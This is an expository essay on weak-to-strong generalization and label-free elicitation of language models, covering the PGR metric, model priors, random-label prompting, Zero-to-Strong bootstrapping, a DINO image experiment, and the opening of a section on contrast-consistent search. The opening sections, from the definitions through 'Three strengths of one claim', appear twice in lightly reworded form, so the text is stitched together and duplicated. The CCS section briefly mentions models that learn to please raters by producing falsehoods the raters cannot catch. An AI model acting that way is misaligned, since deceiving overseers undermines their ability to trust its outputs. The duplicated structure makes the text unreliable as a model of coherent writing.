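# Eliciting a strong model without labels, and what its success says about weak supervision

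## What weak labels, strong models and priors are

A capable model trained on the error-prone answers of a less capable one often becomes more accurate than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023) gave this phenomenon its name and studied it as a stand-in for a problem that nobody could yet study directly. People steer today's language models by judging their outputs, which stops working once a model produces things people can't judge, such as a million lines of intricate code. A small model teaching a large one has the same structure, but the experimenter has the right answers and can check the results.

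Other researchers use no teacher. In label-free elicitation, a model performs a task although nobody has supplied a label (a correct or supposedly correct answer) for any of that task's examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a label-free method matched training on correct answers on two standard benchmarks, one about common misconceptions and one about school mathematics. If the large model reaches about the same accuracy with no labels, weak labels may contribute very little, and nearly all the information may already have been in the large model.

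### Base models, prompting and fine-tuning

A language model starts out as a network of random numerical weights. Pretraining adjusts those weights until the network is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which will continue any text it is given but doesn't readily follow instructions. Companies make chat assistants by training base models further on human demonstrations and judgements. Wen and colleagues cite nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgements for the Llama 2 chat models. Experiments on weak labels mostly start from base models. This helps because an assistant has already been trained on so many human labels that the effect of one more set would be hard to see.

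The simplest way to get a base model to do a task is zero-shot prompting, a written request with no worked examples. For SciQ, a collection of science questions, Burns and colleagues wrote a prompt explaining that a question and an answer follow, and asking for a 1 if the answer is correct and a 0 if not. Few-shot prompting adds a few labeled examples above the new question. Those labels can come from the benchmark, a weak model or a coin toss, so few-shot prompting can be used to test how much the labels matter. Neither kind of prompting changes the model's weights.

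Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by resuming training on labelled examples of a single task. For yes-or-no tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the model's last layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with a two-output classifier, then went through the training data twice. Fine-tuning can add or destroy abilities, whereas a zero-shot prompt can only use those the base model already has.

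Golden labels are the answers that a benchmark counts as correct. They are a better reference than the alternative labels, but on matters of taste they may not be objectively correct. For example, on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies, Wen and colleagues use the majority vote of four people as the golden label for the test set, while the weaker "human label" in the training set is one person's opinion.

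### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. In each dataset the two answers are about equally common, so blind guessing scores 50%.

1. They split the examples in half and fine-tuned a small model on the golden labels of one half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor answered the questions in the other half. Its answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels, and the experimenters fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on them.
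3. For comparison, they fine-tuned the large model on golden labels instead. The accuracy it then reaches is the strong ceiling.

The weak labels in these datasets are probabilities, so an example that the supervisor rates 0.95 influences the student more than one it rates 0.55. The same procedure, with small changes, was also used for chess puzzles, where the model must give the best next move, and for the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a person will prefer.

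It isn't obvious that this should work, because with unlimited data a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor, including its errors. In practice, students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, though by margins that varied a great deal from task to task. Burns and colleagues had expected something like this. Their reasoning, which is where the dispute begins, was that the supervisor doesn't need to teach the student any new skill, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows".

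### Performance gap recovered, and what it leaves out

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues express the student's accuracy as a position between its supervisor and its ceiling. They call the figure performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

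PGR is more sensitive to small differences in student accuracy when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is narrow. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a weak model with 1.8 billion parameters scores 83.80% on SciQ, and the ceiling, from a model with 14 billion, is 93.40%. The gap is 9.6 points, so one extra point of student accuracy adds about 0.10 to PGR, twice as much as in the worked example.

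The ceiling also depends on how many golden labels the strong model is trained on. Burns and colleagues describe it, intuitively, as everything the strong model knows. But in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 percentage points when the training set grew from roughly 2,000 to roughly 30,000 examples. They think the larger runs likely teach the model something new. If so, a ceiling set with many thousands of golden labels measures both what the model already knew and what the labels taught it, and a student can have a low PGR even after all its prior knowledge has been elicited.

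A worse omission, for judging what weak labels contribute, is that PGR doesn't subtract what the strong student could do with no labels. The scale starts at the supervisor's accuracy, which *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) calls the "weak floor", but the strong model's own zero-shot accuracy may be higher or lower than that. If the strong model in the example with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% scores 50% zero-shot, training on weak labels has raised its accuracy by 20 points. If it scores 75% zero-shot, the same training has lowered its accuracy by 5 points. PGR is 0.5 in both cases. Burns and colleagues found such losses on chess puzzles, where some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with a zero-shot prompt. The models' pretraining data had included chess games.

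*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) pairs PGR with the outperforming ratio, which divides the excess error of a strong model fine-tuned on a limited set of clean labels by that of the weakly supervised student. A value above 1 means the student has the lower excess error. This helps someone decide whether to fine-tune the strong model directly on a few good labels. But both models are trained on labels, so the ratio doesn't show how well the strong model would do without them. The simpler remedy is to run a label-free baseline and report it alongside the PGR, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues do with a zero-shot prompt in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

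### What "prior" means

Someone asks a friend to help shelve books and demonstrates with six, putting three detective novels on the left and three cookery books on the right. The novels all happen to have black covers and the cookery books white ones, so the six placements fit "sort by subject" and "sort by colour" equally well. The next book is a cookery book with a black cover. Most friends would put it on the right without asking, because they have seen a lot of bookshelves and few were sorted by colour.

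A model's prior here means what the pretrained model brings to a task before it gets any labels for it. The prior includes knowledge, like the friend's ability to tell a cookery book from a detective novel, and a tendency to settle on some concepts before others, like subject before colour. A concept is salient to a model if the model readily settles on it when nothing else singles it out.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes the idea by treating the pretrained model as the prior. The model assigns a probability to every possible set of answers to a batch of questions. The more probable a set is, the shorter its description when encoded with the model. Searching for the most probable set therefore means looking for the answers that are least surprising together under the model.

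Priors can be wrong. If the owner sorts by colour, the friend will misfile books until someone shows a black cookery book going on the left. That one label corrects the friend where the earlier six could not. Wen, Ankner and colleagues deliberately built such a case. They pretended to like poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun", and marked that one as the better. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem is better. Their label-free method did no better than guessing, as they had expected, because a general notion of poetic quality doesn't favour poems about the sun. The model would need either labels or a sentence of instruction to learn that preference.

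The model's prior also has human sources. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data contained, at least implicitly, simple science questions like those in SciQ. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes label-free methods as semi-supervised when the whole pipeline, including pretraining, is considered. "Label-free" means that the method uses no labels for the task at hand. People wrote most of the text the model learned from, and some of that text will have discussed the test questions themselves.

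### Three strengths of one claim

The claim that the prior does nearly all the work can mean any of these:

- (a) Weak labels only tell the model which task is meant.
- (b) Weak labels add nothing once a prompt has named the task.
- (c) Weak labels do harm, so that the model would have done better without them.

Claim (a) still gives the labels a role, and it is close to what Burns and colleagues proposed. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) restates the idea that weak supervision draws out latent knowledge rather than instilling entirely new capabilities. Its analysis can't settle whether real models behave that way, because it assumes that the strong model learned the relevant features in pretraining. Experiments can test this. If labels only identify the task, it should matter little whether each one is correct, and a handful, carrying a few bits of information, should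 work about as well as thousands. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found something similar for few-shot prompts. Replacing the correct labels with random ones barely hurt accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, while the set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format all mattered. Accuracy that keeps rising with more weak labels, or more accurate ones, well after the task is clear would be evidence against (a). So would a student that repeats its supervisor's particular mistakes, because knowing which task to do would not tell it what those mistakes are.

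To test (b), we can compare a strong model under a good zero-shot prompt with the same model after training on weak labels. A tie supports the claim, and a clear lead for the trained model counts against it. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports some contrary evidence. Before any weak supervision, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did notably badly zero-shot on two sets of mathematics problems, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model's abilities had not yet been elicited. But a poor zero-shot score may only reflect a poor prompt. I think a further confound matters more than the wording of prompts.

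## What weak labels, strong models and priors are

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model is trained on the error-prone answers of a less capable one and ends up more accurate than its teacher, as often happens. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper published that December. People steer today's language models by judging their outputs, and that breaks down once a model produces things people can't judge, such as a million lines of intricate code. Nobody could yet study this problem directly, so they used a small model teaching a large one as a stand-in. There, too, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, but the experimenter has the right answers and can check the results.

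Other researchers use no teacher. In label-free elicitation, a model performs a task without a label (a correct or supposedly correct answer) for any of the task's examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a label-free method matched training on correct answers on two standard benchmarks, one about common misconceptions and one about school mathematics. If the large model reaches about the same accuracy with no labels, the weak labels may contribute very little, and nearly all the information may already have been in the large model.

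### Base models, prompting and fine-tuning

A language model starts as a network of random numerical weights. Pretraining adjusts those weights until the network is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model will continue any text it is given, but it doesn't readily follow instructions. Companies make chat assistants by training base models further on human demonstrations and judgements. Wen and colleagues cite nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgements for the Llama 2 chat models. Experiments on weak labels mostly start from base models. This helps because an assistant has already been trained on so many human labels that the effect of one more set would be hard to see.

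Prompting gets a base model to do a task without changing its weights. The simplest method is zero-shot prompting, a written request with no worked examples. For SciQ, a collection of science questions, Burns and colleagues wrote a prompt explaining that a question and an answer follow, and asking for a 1 if the answer is correct and a 0 if not. Few-shot prompting adds a few finished examples, each with its label, above the new question. Those labels can come from the benchmark or a weak model, or be assigned at random, so few-shot prompting can be used to test how much the labels matter.

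Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by resuming training on labelled examples of a single task. For yes-or-no tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the model's last layer, which ordinarily picks the next piece of text, with a two-output classifier, then trained for two passes over the data. A zero-shot prompt can draw only on abilities the base model already has, whereas fine-tuning can add new abilities or destroy existing ones.

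Golden labels are the answers that a benchmark counts as correct. When the question is a matter of taste, a golden label may only be a more stable opinion than one person's. For example, on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies, Wen and colleagues use the majority vote of four people as the golden label for the test set, while the "human label" in the training set is one person's opinion.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

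Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. The two answers were about equally frequent, so random guessing would score about 50%.

1. They split the examples in half and fine-tuned a small model on the golden labels of one half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor answered the questions in the other half. Its answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels, and the experimenters fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on them.
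3. For comparison, they fine-tuned the large model on golden labels instead. The accuracy it then reaches is the strong ceiling.

The weak labels in these datasets are probabilities, so an example the supervisor rates 0.95 influences the student more than one it rates 0.55. The same procedure, with small changes, was also used for chess puzzles, where the model must give the best next move, and for the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a person will prefer.

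Students trained on weak labels beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, though by margins that varied a great deal from task to task. This result isn't obvious, because with unlimited data a student that fit the weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor, errors included. Burns and colleagues hoped for it because, on their account, the supervisor doesn't need to teach the student any new skill, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows".

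### Performance gap recovered, and what it leaves out

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues express the student's accuracy as a position between its supervisor and its ceiling. They call the figure performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative number.

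PGR magnifies small differences in student accuracy when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is narrow. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a weak model with 1.8 billion parameters scores 83.80% on SciQ, and the ceiling, from a model with 14 billion, is 93.40%. The gap is 9.6 points, so one extra point of student accuracy adds about 0.10 to PGR, twice as much as in the worked example.

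The ceiling also varies with the number of golden labels. Burns and colleagues describe it, intuitively, as everything the strong model knows. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 percentage points when they enlarged the training set from roughly 2,000 to roughly 30,000 examples. They think the larger runs likely teach the model something new. If so, a ceiling trained on many thousands of golden labels measures both what the model already knew and what the labels taught it, and a student can have a low PGR even after all its prior knowledge has been elicited.

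PGR has a worse omission for the question of what weak labels contribute, because it never subtracts what the strong student could do without labels. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) calls the supervisor's accuracy the "weak floor", and PGR is measured from there, but the strong model's own zero-shot accuracy may be above or below it. If the strong model in the 60, 70 and 80 example scores 50% zero-shot, training on weak labels has raised its accuracy by 20 points. If it scores 75% zero-shot, the same training has lowered its accuracy by 5 points, yet PGR is 0.5 in both cases. Burns and colleagues found such a loss on chess puzzles, where some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model did zero-shot. The zero-shot baseline was strong because the pretraining data had included chess games.

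*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) pairs PGR with the outperforming ratio, which is the excess error of a strong model fine-tuned on a limited set of clean labels divided by the excess error of the weakly supervised student. A value above 1 favours the student. The ratio helps someone decide whether to spend a small budget of good labels directly on the strong model, but both models are trained on labels, so it doesn't show how well the strong model does without them. The simpler remedy is to also run a label-free baseline, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues do with a zero-shot prompt in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

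### What "prior" means

Suppose someone asks a friend to help shelve books and demonstrates with six, putting three detective novels on the left and three cookery books on the right. The novels all have black covers and the cookery books all have white ones, so the six placements fit "sort by subject" and "sort by colour" equally well. If the next book is a cookery book with a black cover, most friends would put it on the right without asking, because they have seen many bookshelves and few were sorted by colour.

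A model's prior here means what the pretrained model brings to a task before it sees any of the task's labels. This includes knowledge, like the friend's ability to tell a cookery book from a detective novel, and a tendency to settle on some concepts before others, like subject before colour. A concept is salient to a model if the model readily settles on it when nothing else singles it out.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives the idea a mathematical form by using the pretrained model as the prior. The model assigns a probability to every possible set of answers to a batch of questions. The more probable a set is, the shorter its description when encoded with the model, so searching for the most probable set means searching for the answers that together have the shortest description.

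Priors can be wrong. If the owner sorts by colour, the friend will misfile books until someone shows a black cookery book going on the left. That one label rules out the friend's assumption, which the first six did not. Wen, Ankner and colleagues constructed a similar case by imagining a person who likes poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun" and marked that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. As they expected, their label-free method did no better than guessing, because a general notion of poetic quality doesn't include a preference for the sun. The model would need labels or a sentence of instruction to identify that preference.

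A model's prior comes partly from human input. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data contained, at least implicitly, simple science questions like those in SciQ. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes label-free methods as semi-supervised when the whole training pipeline is counted. "Label-free" therefore means without labels for the task at hand, and the model may already have learned from a good deal of human input.

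### Three strengths of one claim

The claim that the prior does nearly all the work can mean any of these:

- (a) Weak labels only tell the model which task the experimenter has in mind.
- (b) Weak labels add nothing once a prompt has named the task.
- (c) Weak labels do harm, so that the model would have done better without them.

Under claim (a) the labels still matter, and the claim is close to what Burns and colleagues proposed. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) restates it, saying that weak supervision draws out latent knowledge and does not instil entirely new capabilities. Its mathematics can't settle whether real models behave that way, because it assumes that the strong model has pretraining knowledge of the relevant features, but experiments can. If labels only identify the task, it should matter little whether each one is correct, and a handful, containing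 a few bits of information, should work about as well as thousands. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found something similar for few-shot prompts. Replacing the correct labels with random ones barely hurt accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, while the set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format all mattered. It would count against (a) if accuracy kept rising as the weak labels became more numerous or more accurate, long after the task was clear, or if the student repeated its supervisor's particular mistakes, which it wouldn't learn just from being shown which task to do.

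Testing (b) means comparing a strong model's accuracy under a good zero-shot prompt with its accuracy after training on weak labels. A tie supports the claim, and a clear lead for the trained student counts against it. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* gives some evidence against the claim. Before any weak supervision, Llama 2 70B did notably badly zero-shot on two sets of mathematics problems, which fits the paper's hypothesis that the model's abilities had not yet come out. But a poor zero-shot score may only reflect a poor prompt. Fine-tuning also both supplies the labels and gives the model practice at answering in the required form. A fairer control is to fine-tune the same model on labels it produced itself. If that control ties with the weakly supervised student, the weak labels added nothing, even if the student beats the zero-shot prompt. Claim (b) doesn't apply to a task that nobody can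 put into words, but the sun poems task can be described in one sentence.

To support claim (c), a weakly supervised student must score below the same model without labels. Falling short of the golden-label ceiling isn't enough, and neither is a PGR near zero. The chess students that scored below a zero-shot baseline meet this standard, as do some results in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024). In its persona experiment, where the strong model had a style to learn, direct fine-tuning on weak labels left answer accuracy substantially below that of the untouched model, and the damage grew as the labels got worse. Training the strong model on improved versions of those labels brought its accuracy close to the untouched model's or above it. That recovery narrows the claim, since part of the damage came from copying the labels closely and not from weak supervision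 as such. Tasks on which a weakly supervised student beats the best label-free result from the same model would refute (c) as a general statement.

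## Prompting with no labels, weak labels and random labels

The easiest way to test whether weak labels add anything is to change only the labels in the prompt and keep the model's weights fixed.

### How a prompt turns a base model into a classifier

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To classify with it, the experimenter writes a prompt that stops where the answer belongs and picks the permitted answer with the highest probability. If the model assigns 0.30 to "1" (correct) and 0.10 to "0" (incorrect) after a SciQ prompt, the prediction is 1. The experimenter ignores the remaining 0.60, which belongs to continuations that don't answer the question. Dividing 0.30 by the two answers' total of 0.40 gives 0.75, which can serve as the model's confidence.

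The zero-shot prediction for an input x is the permitted label y that maximises P(y | x). With k worked examples in the prompt, the prediction is the permitted label that maximises P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x). The example labels y₁ to yₖ shift the probabilities even when the labels are wrong.

The direct method gives the model the input and predicts the label it finds most probable, P(y | x). The channel method puts the label first in the prompt and predicts the label that makes the input most probable, P(x | y). Wrong labels affect the two methods differently.

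### Prompting the GPT-4 family

Burns and colleagues tried prompting on seven of their 22 language tasks: SciQ, three sets of questions about a passage or a social situation (CosmosQA, QuAIL and Social IQa), and three sets of moral judgements (Deontology, Justice and Virtue). Each task had a short custom instruction like the one for SciQ. For 5-shot prompting, they added five labelled examples. The students were base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven powers of ten.

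They first used ground-truth labels throughout. Zero-shot and 5-shot accuracy was poor at most model sizes but rose steeply at the largest, where 5-shot prompting became competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. They concluded that getting the relevant knowledge out of the largest models is fairly easy.

Burns and colleagues then had a weak supervisor label the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with five golden labels, and it improved as the supervisor got stronger. For small students, 5-shot prompting with weak labels did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. For the largest students, it matched or beat fine-tuning. Fine-tuning generally stayed ahead only when they added a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for keeping its own predictions when they differ from the supervisor's.

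Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits, and fine-tuning used far more labels than that. A tie between five-label prompting and fine-tuning suggests that, for the largest models, the weak labels in ordinary fine-tuning mostly served to indicate the task, which is claim (a). The gap between five weak labels and five golden ones is harder, but not impossible, to reconcile with that claim. One wrong label in five is a fifth of the evidence about the task, so it may make the task less clear without teaching the model anything false about science or ethics.

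These 2023 results come from what Burns and colleagues call an initial experiment. They plot the results as curves averaged over the seven tasks and don't discuss how five weak labels compare with the bare instruction, which is the comparison claim (b) depends on.

### Random labels in the prompt

Under claim (a), the example labels shouldn't need to be correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested the extreme case by drawing the labels of the examples (usually 16) at random from the permitted set. It covered six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using both the direct and the channel method on up to 26 datasets. Scores were 0 to 5 points lower than with gold labels, and the average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

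When every label was wrong, the prompts still kept 92%, 97% and 100% of the improvement over a prompt with no examples in three of the four cases tested. In the fourth, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than without examples.

To find out what the examples were contributing, the researchers changed one feature at a time:

- Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text cost 3 to 16 points in most of the configurations.
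- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points under the direct method, where the model has to produce a label, and 0 to 2 points under the channel method, where it doesn't.
- Leaving out the labels, or leaving out the inputs and listing only labels, brought the score down to about the level of a prompt with no examples, or below it.

*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found that missing labels had the same effect in detecting illicit promotion. A Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabeled examples than it did zero-shot.

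The models in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* seem to have learned the link between input and answer from pretraining text, where praise in a review tends to occur near words like "positive". The paper concludes that the label-free baseline is higher than a bare instruction suggests, because anyone with unlabelled inputs can pair them with random labels. A study that compares weak labels only with a bare instruction may therefore attribute a gain to them that random labels would also have produced.

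### When correct labels matter

The average loss is a few points, but it varies widely between tasks. Even in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points when classifying the sentiment of financial news. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a far larger gap for the same model on a hate speech dataset, where its accuracy was as much as 80 points higher with all-correct examples than with all-incorrect ones.

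The researchers in that study fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct examples and called its slope the sensitivity. Across 17 classification datasets in their setup, the average sensitivity was as high as 0.309, meaning that accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of labels corrupted. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, for hate speech. Part of the effect comes from changing the proportions of the labels, which matters when one label is much more common than the others. But when the researchers balanced the labels in the prompts for the imbalanced datasets, the average sensitivity was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for the other.

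The datasets with low sensitivity were mostly those on which the model barely beat guessing. This weakens the earlier finding, because scrambling the labels can't lower accuracy much when the model can't do the task. However, the same study found that more detailed task descriptions made the labels matter less without hurting accuracy, as claim (b) would predict. The channel method also reduced sensitivity.

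Two other studies identify conditions under which models do use the labels. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) tested examples chosen for their similarity to the test input. With these examples, random labels substantially lowered accuracy on almost all of the datasets, presumably because the label on a near-duplicate is strong evidence about the answer. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) covers models that take audio as input. Shuffling the labels among the examples made their speech transcription worse, but they kept to the required output format just as well. A transcript can't be picked from a short list of permitted answers, so the examples have to convey more than which answers are allowed.

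Larger models are also more likely to follow labels that contradict their prior. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignores the examples keeps its accuracy and one that follows them falls below 50%. With every label flipped, small models barely changed their predictions, while the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, which may be why *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, whose largest model was GPT-3, found that sensitivity levelled off beyond 6 billion parameters. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), subtitled "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels", uses the same kind of inversion.

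Wei and colleagues also replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", so the model could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. Small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones very little. On one dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored around chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. Further training on instructions made the PaLM models better at learning such arbitrary labels but worse at following flipped ones. With all labels flipped, the base models' accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance.

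A larger student has a better prior and also learns better from the labels in its prompt, including wrong ones. The model can learn flipped labels because they follow a consistent rule, which random labels do not. A weak supervisor's labels are mostly right, and where its mistakes follow a pattern, a large model could probably learn that pattern.

### Zero-to-Strong: starting from random labels and iterating

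Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, use random labels as a starting point. They assume that the experimenter has unlabelled inputs and a list of permitted labels, but no golden labels and no weak supervisor. The procedure is a form of bootstrapping, in which a model's predictions from one round become the example labels of the next:

1. Take a few inputs, give them random labels and put them in a prompt.
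2. Have the model label the training set with that prompt, and record its confidence in each answer.
3. Keep the most confident examples, spread evenly over the permitted labels, with the model's own answers attached.
4. Use them as the examples in the next prompt, and repeat for up to four rounds.

For mathematics word problems, the starting examples are worked solutions with the reasoning out of order. The model then solves each problem ten times, and its confidence is the share of solutions that agree on the final answer.

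The table gives average scores, as percentages, for two base models. Cells with three figures give the scores for prompts with 4, 8 and 16 examples. The classification scores are macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally, and the mathematics scores are accuracy.

| Tasks | Model | Zero-shot | Random or invalid examples | Golden examples | Zero-to-Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 classification tasks | Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 42.7 / 50.3 / 43.8 | 53.3 / 56.6 / 61.1 | 57.5 / 63.2 / 61.4 |
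| 17 classification tasks | Mistral-7B | 36.1 | 45.3 / 51.0 / 45.9 | 57.5 / 57.5 / 60.5 | 61.1 / 62.4 / 60.1 |
| 2 tasks with 28 and 77 classes | Llama-3-8B | 21.4 | 4.5 / 3.7 / 2.5 | 21.0 / 26.5 / 29.1 | 24.6 / 27.2 / 33.4 |
| 2 tasks with 28 and 77 classes | Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 5.3 / 3.6 / 2.3 | 17.1 / 26.1 / 26.4 | 21.1 / 23.3 / 32.7 |
| 2 sets of mathematics problems | Llama-3-8B | 53.5 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
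| 2 sets of mathematics problems | Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 35.4 | 53.4 | 49.0 |

On the 17 ordinary classification tasks, the method beat golden examples in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.4 points in the sixth. The random-label scores on the same tasks are further evidence that labels matter. With 16 examples, golden labels raised Llama-3-8B's score by 20.4 points over zero-shot, while random labels raised it by only 3.1, about 85% less. With 8 examples, the gain from random labels was about 40% smaller.

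With random labels, both models did far worse on the two tasks with many classes than they did with no examples. The iterations still raised Llama-3-8B's score from 2.5 with 16 randomly labeled examples to 33.4. Mistral-7B with 4 or 8 examples ended slightly below its zero-shot score. Liu and colleagues write that their method gives Mistral-7B its best results whenever there are fewer than 16 examples, but that holds only for the 17 ordinary tasks.

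Zero-to-Strong has an advantage in the comparison with golden examples because it can search the whole training set for good examples, while the golden prompts contain a handful drawn at random or evenly across classes. Liu and colleagues suspect that this selection explains the lead. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) distinguishes between whether an example's label is right and whether the example is useful. Putting golden labels on the inputs that Zero-to-Strong selects would help separate the two. The baselines also don't include a weakly supervised student, so the results show that these models can do without a weak supervisor but not how much one would have added.

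The method still needs a person to indicate the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues started Llama-3-8B from eight different kinds of faulty worked solution. After four rounds, accuracy with seven of them was between 50.3% and 53.8%, compared with 44.3% zero-shot and 55.0% with golden examples. With the eighth kind, solutions unrelated to the question, accuracy fell from 3.9% to 2.8% over the same four rounds.

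Iteration also stops helping fairly soon, even when the procedure is extended to nine rounds. The method works because more confident answers were more often correct. But the accuracy of the selected examples fluctuated and sometimes fell in later rounds, while the model's confidence in them kept rising or levelled off.

### Pretraining leakage

Prompting may do well on these benchmarks because the pretraining data already contains people's answers to similar questions, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Online forums contain science questions with answers, arguments about whether an excuse is valid and many other near-copies of benchmark tasks. In chess, the GPT-4 family's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, written as lists of moves. The researchers wrote their puzzles in the same notation, so a zero-shot chess prompt is an unfinished game.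 The overlap is incomplete because the game records contain the moves people played, while a puzzle asks for the best move.

A model might know things no person has written down, and Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit than knowledge learned from reading people's answers. They conjecture that leakage of people's answers into the training data inflates results for prompting more than for fine-tuning. A prompt encourages the model to continue the text as people would, so prompting should work best on tasks the model expects to encounter in text. Fine-tuning, in their account, pushes the model to output what it knows, however it learned it.

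They left testing the conjecture to future work. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* cites Razeghi and colleagues, who found in 2022 that accuracy with examples in the prompt correlates strongly with how often the relevant terms occur in the pretraining data. This supports the part of the conjecture about prompting but doesn't compare prompting with fine-tuning. If the conjecture is right, a tie between a prompt and a weakly supervised student on SciQ is weak evidence about how they would compare on a task that people have never discussed in writing, where weak labels could contribute much more.

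### A student that nobody can prompt

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment that avoids this kind of leakage. Their students were image models that other researchers had pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. These models take no text, so they can't be prompted. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. Burns and colleagues froze the DINO models' weights and trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict AlexNet's labels. They tested the probe on another 10,000 photographs. As a ceiling for comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on ground-truth labels.

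| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with golden labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.578 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.415 |

Both students beat their supervisor, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend on the student having read the answers. The weak labels also supplied information that the prior couldn't. DINO may well have learned to tell dog breeds apart, but nothing in its pretraining indicates which categories ImageNet uses or what they are called, and instructions can't supply that information. Claim (b) therefore doesn't apply here, while claim (a) might. The stronger student still finished 10.7 points below its ceiling, so even 40,000 of AlexNet's labels didn't bring out everything that golden labels could.

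## Contrast-consistent search

The probe in the DINO experiment still needed AlexNet's 40,000 labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits the same kind of linear probe to a language model's activations without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), a year before the weak-to-strong paper. Collin Burns was the first author of both.

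Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was motivated by a concern that human supervision can teach a model to say false things. A model that learns to imitate people's writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may produce falsehoods the raters can't catch. Either model's activations may still differ between true and false statements. CCS looks for this difference without labels, using the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

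### From questions to a probe

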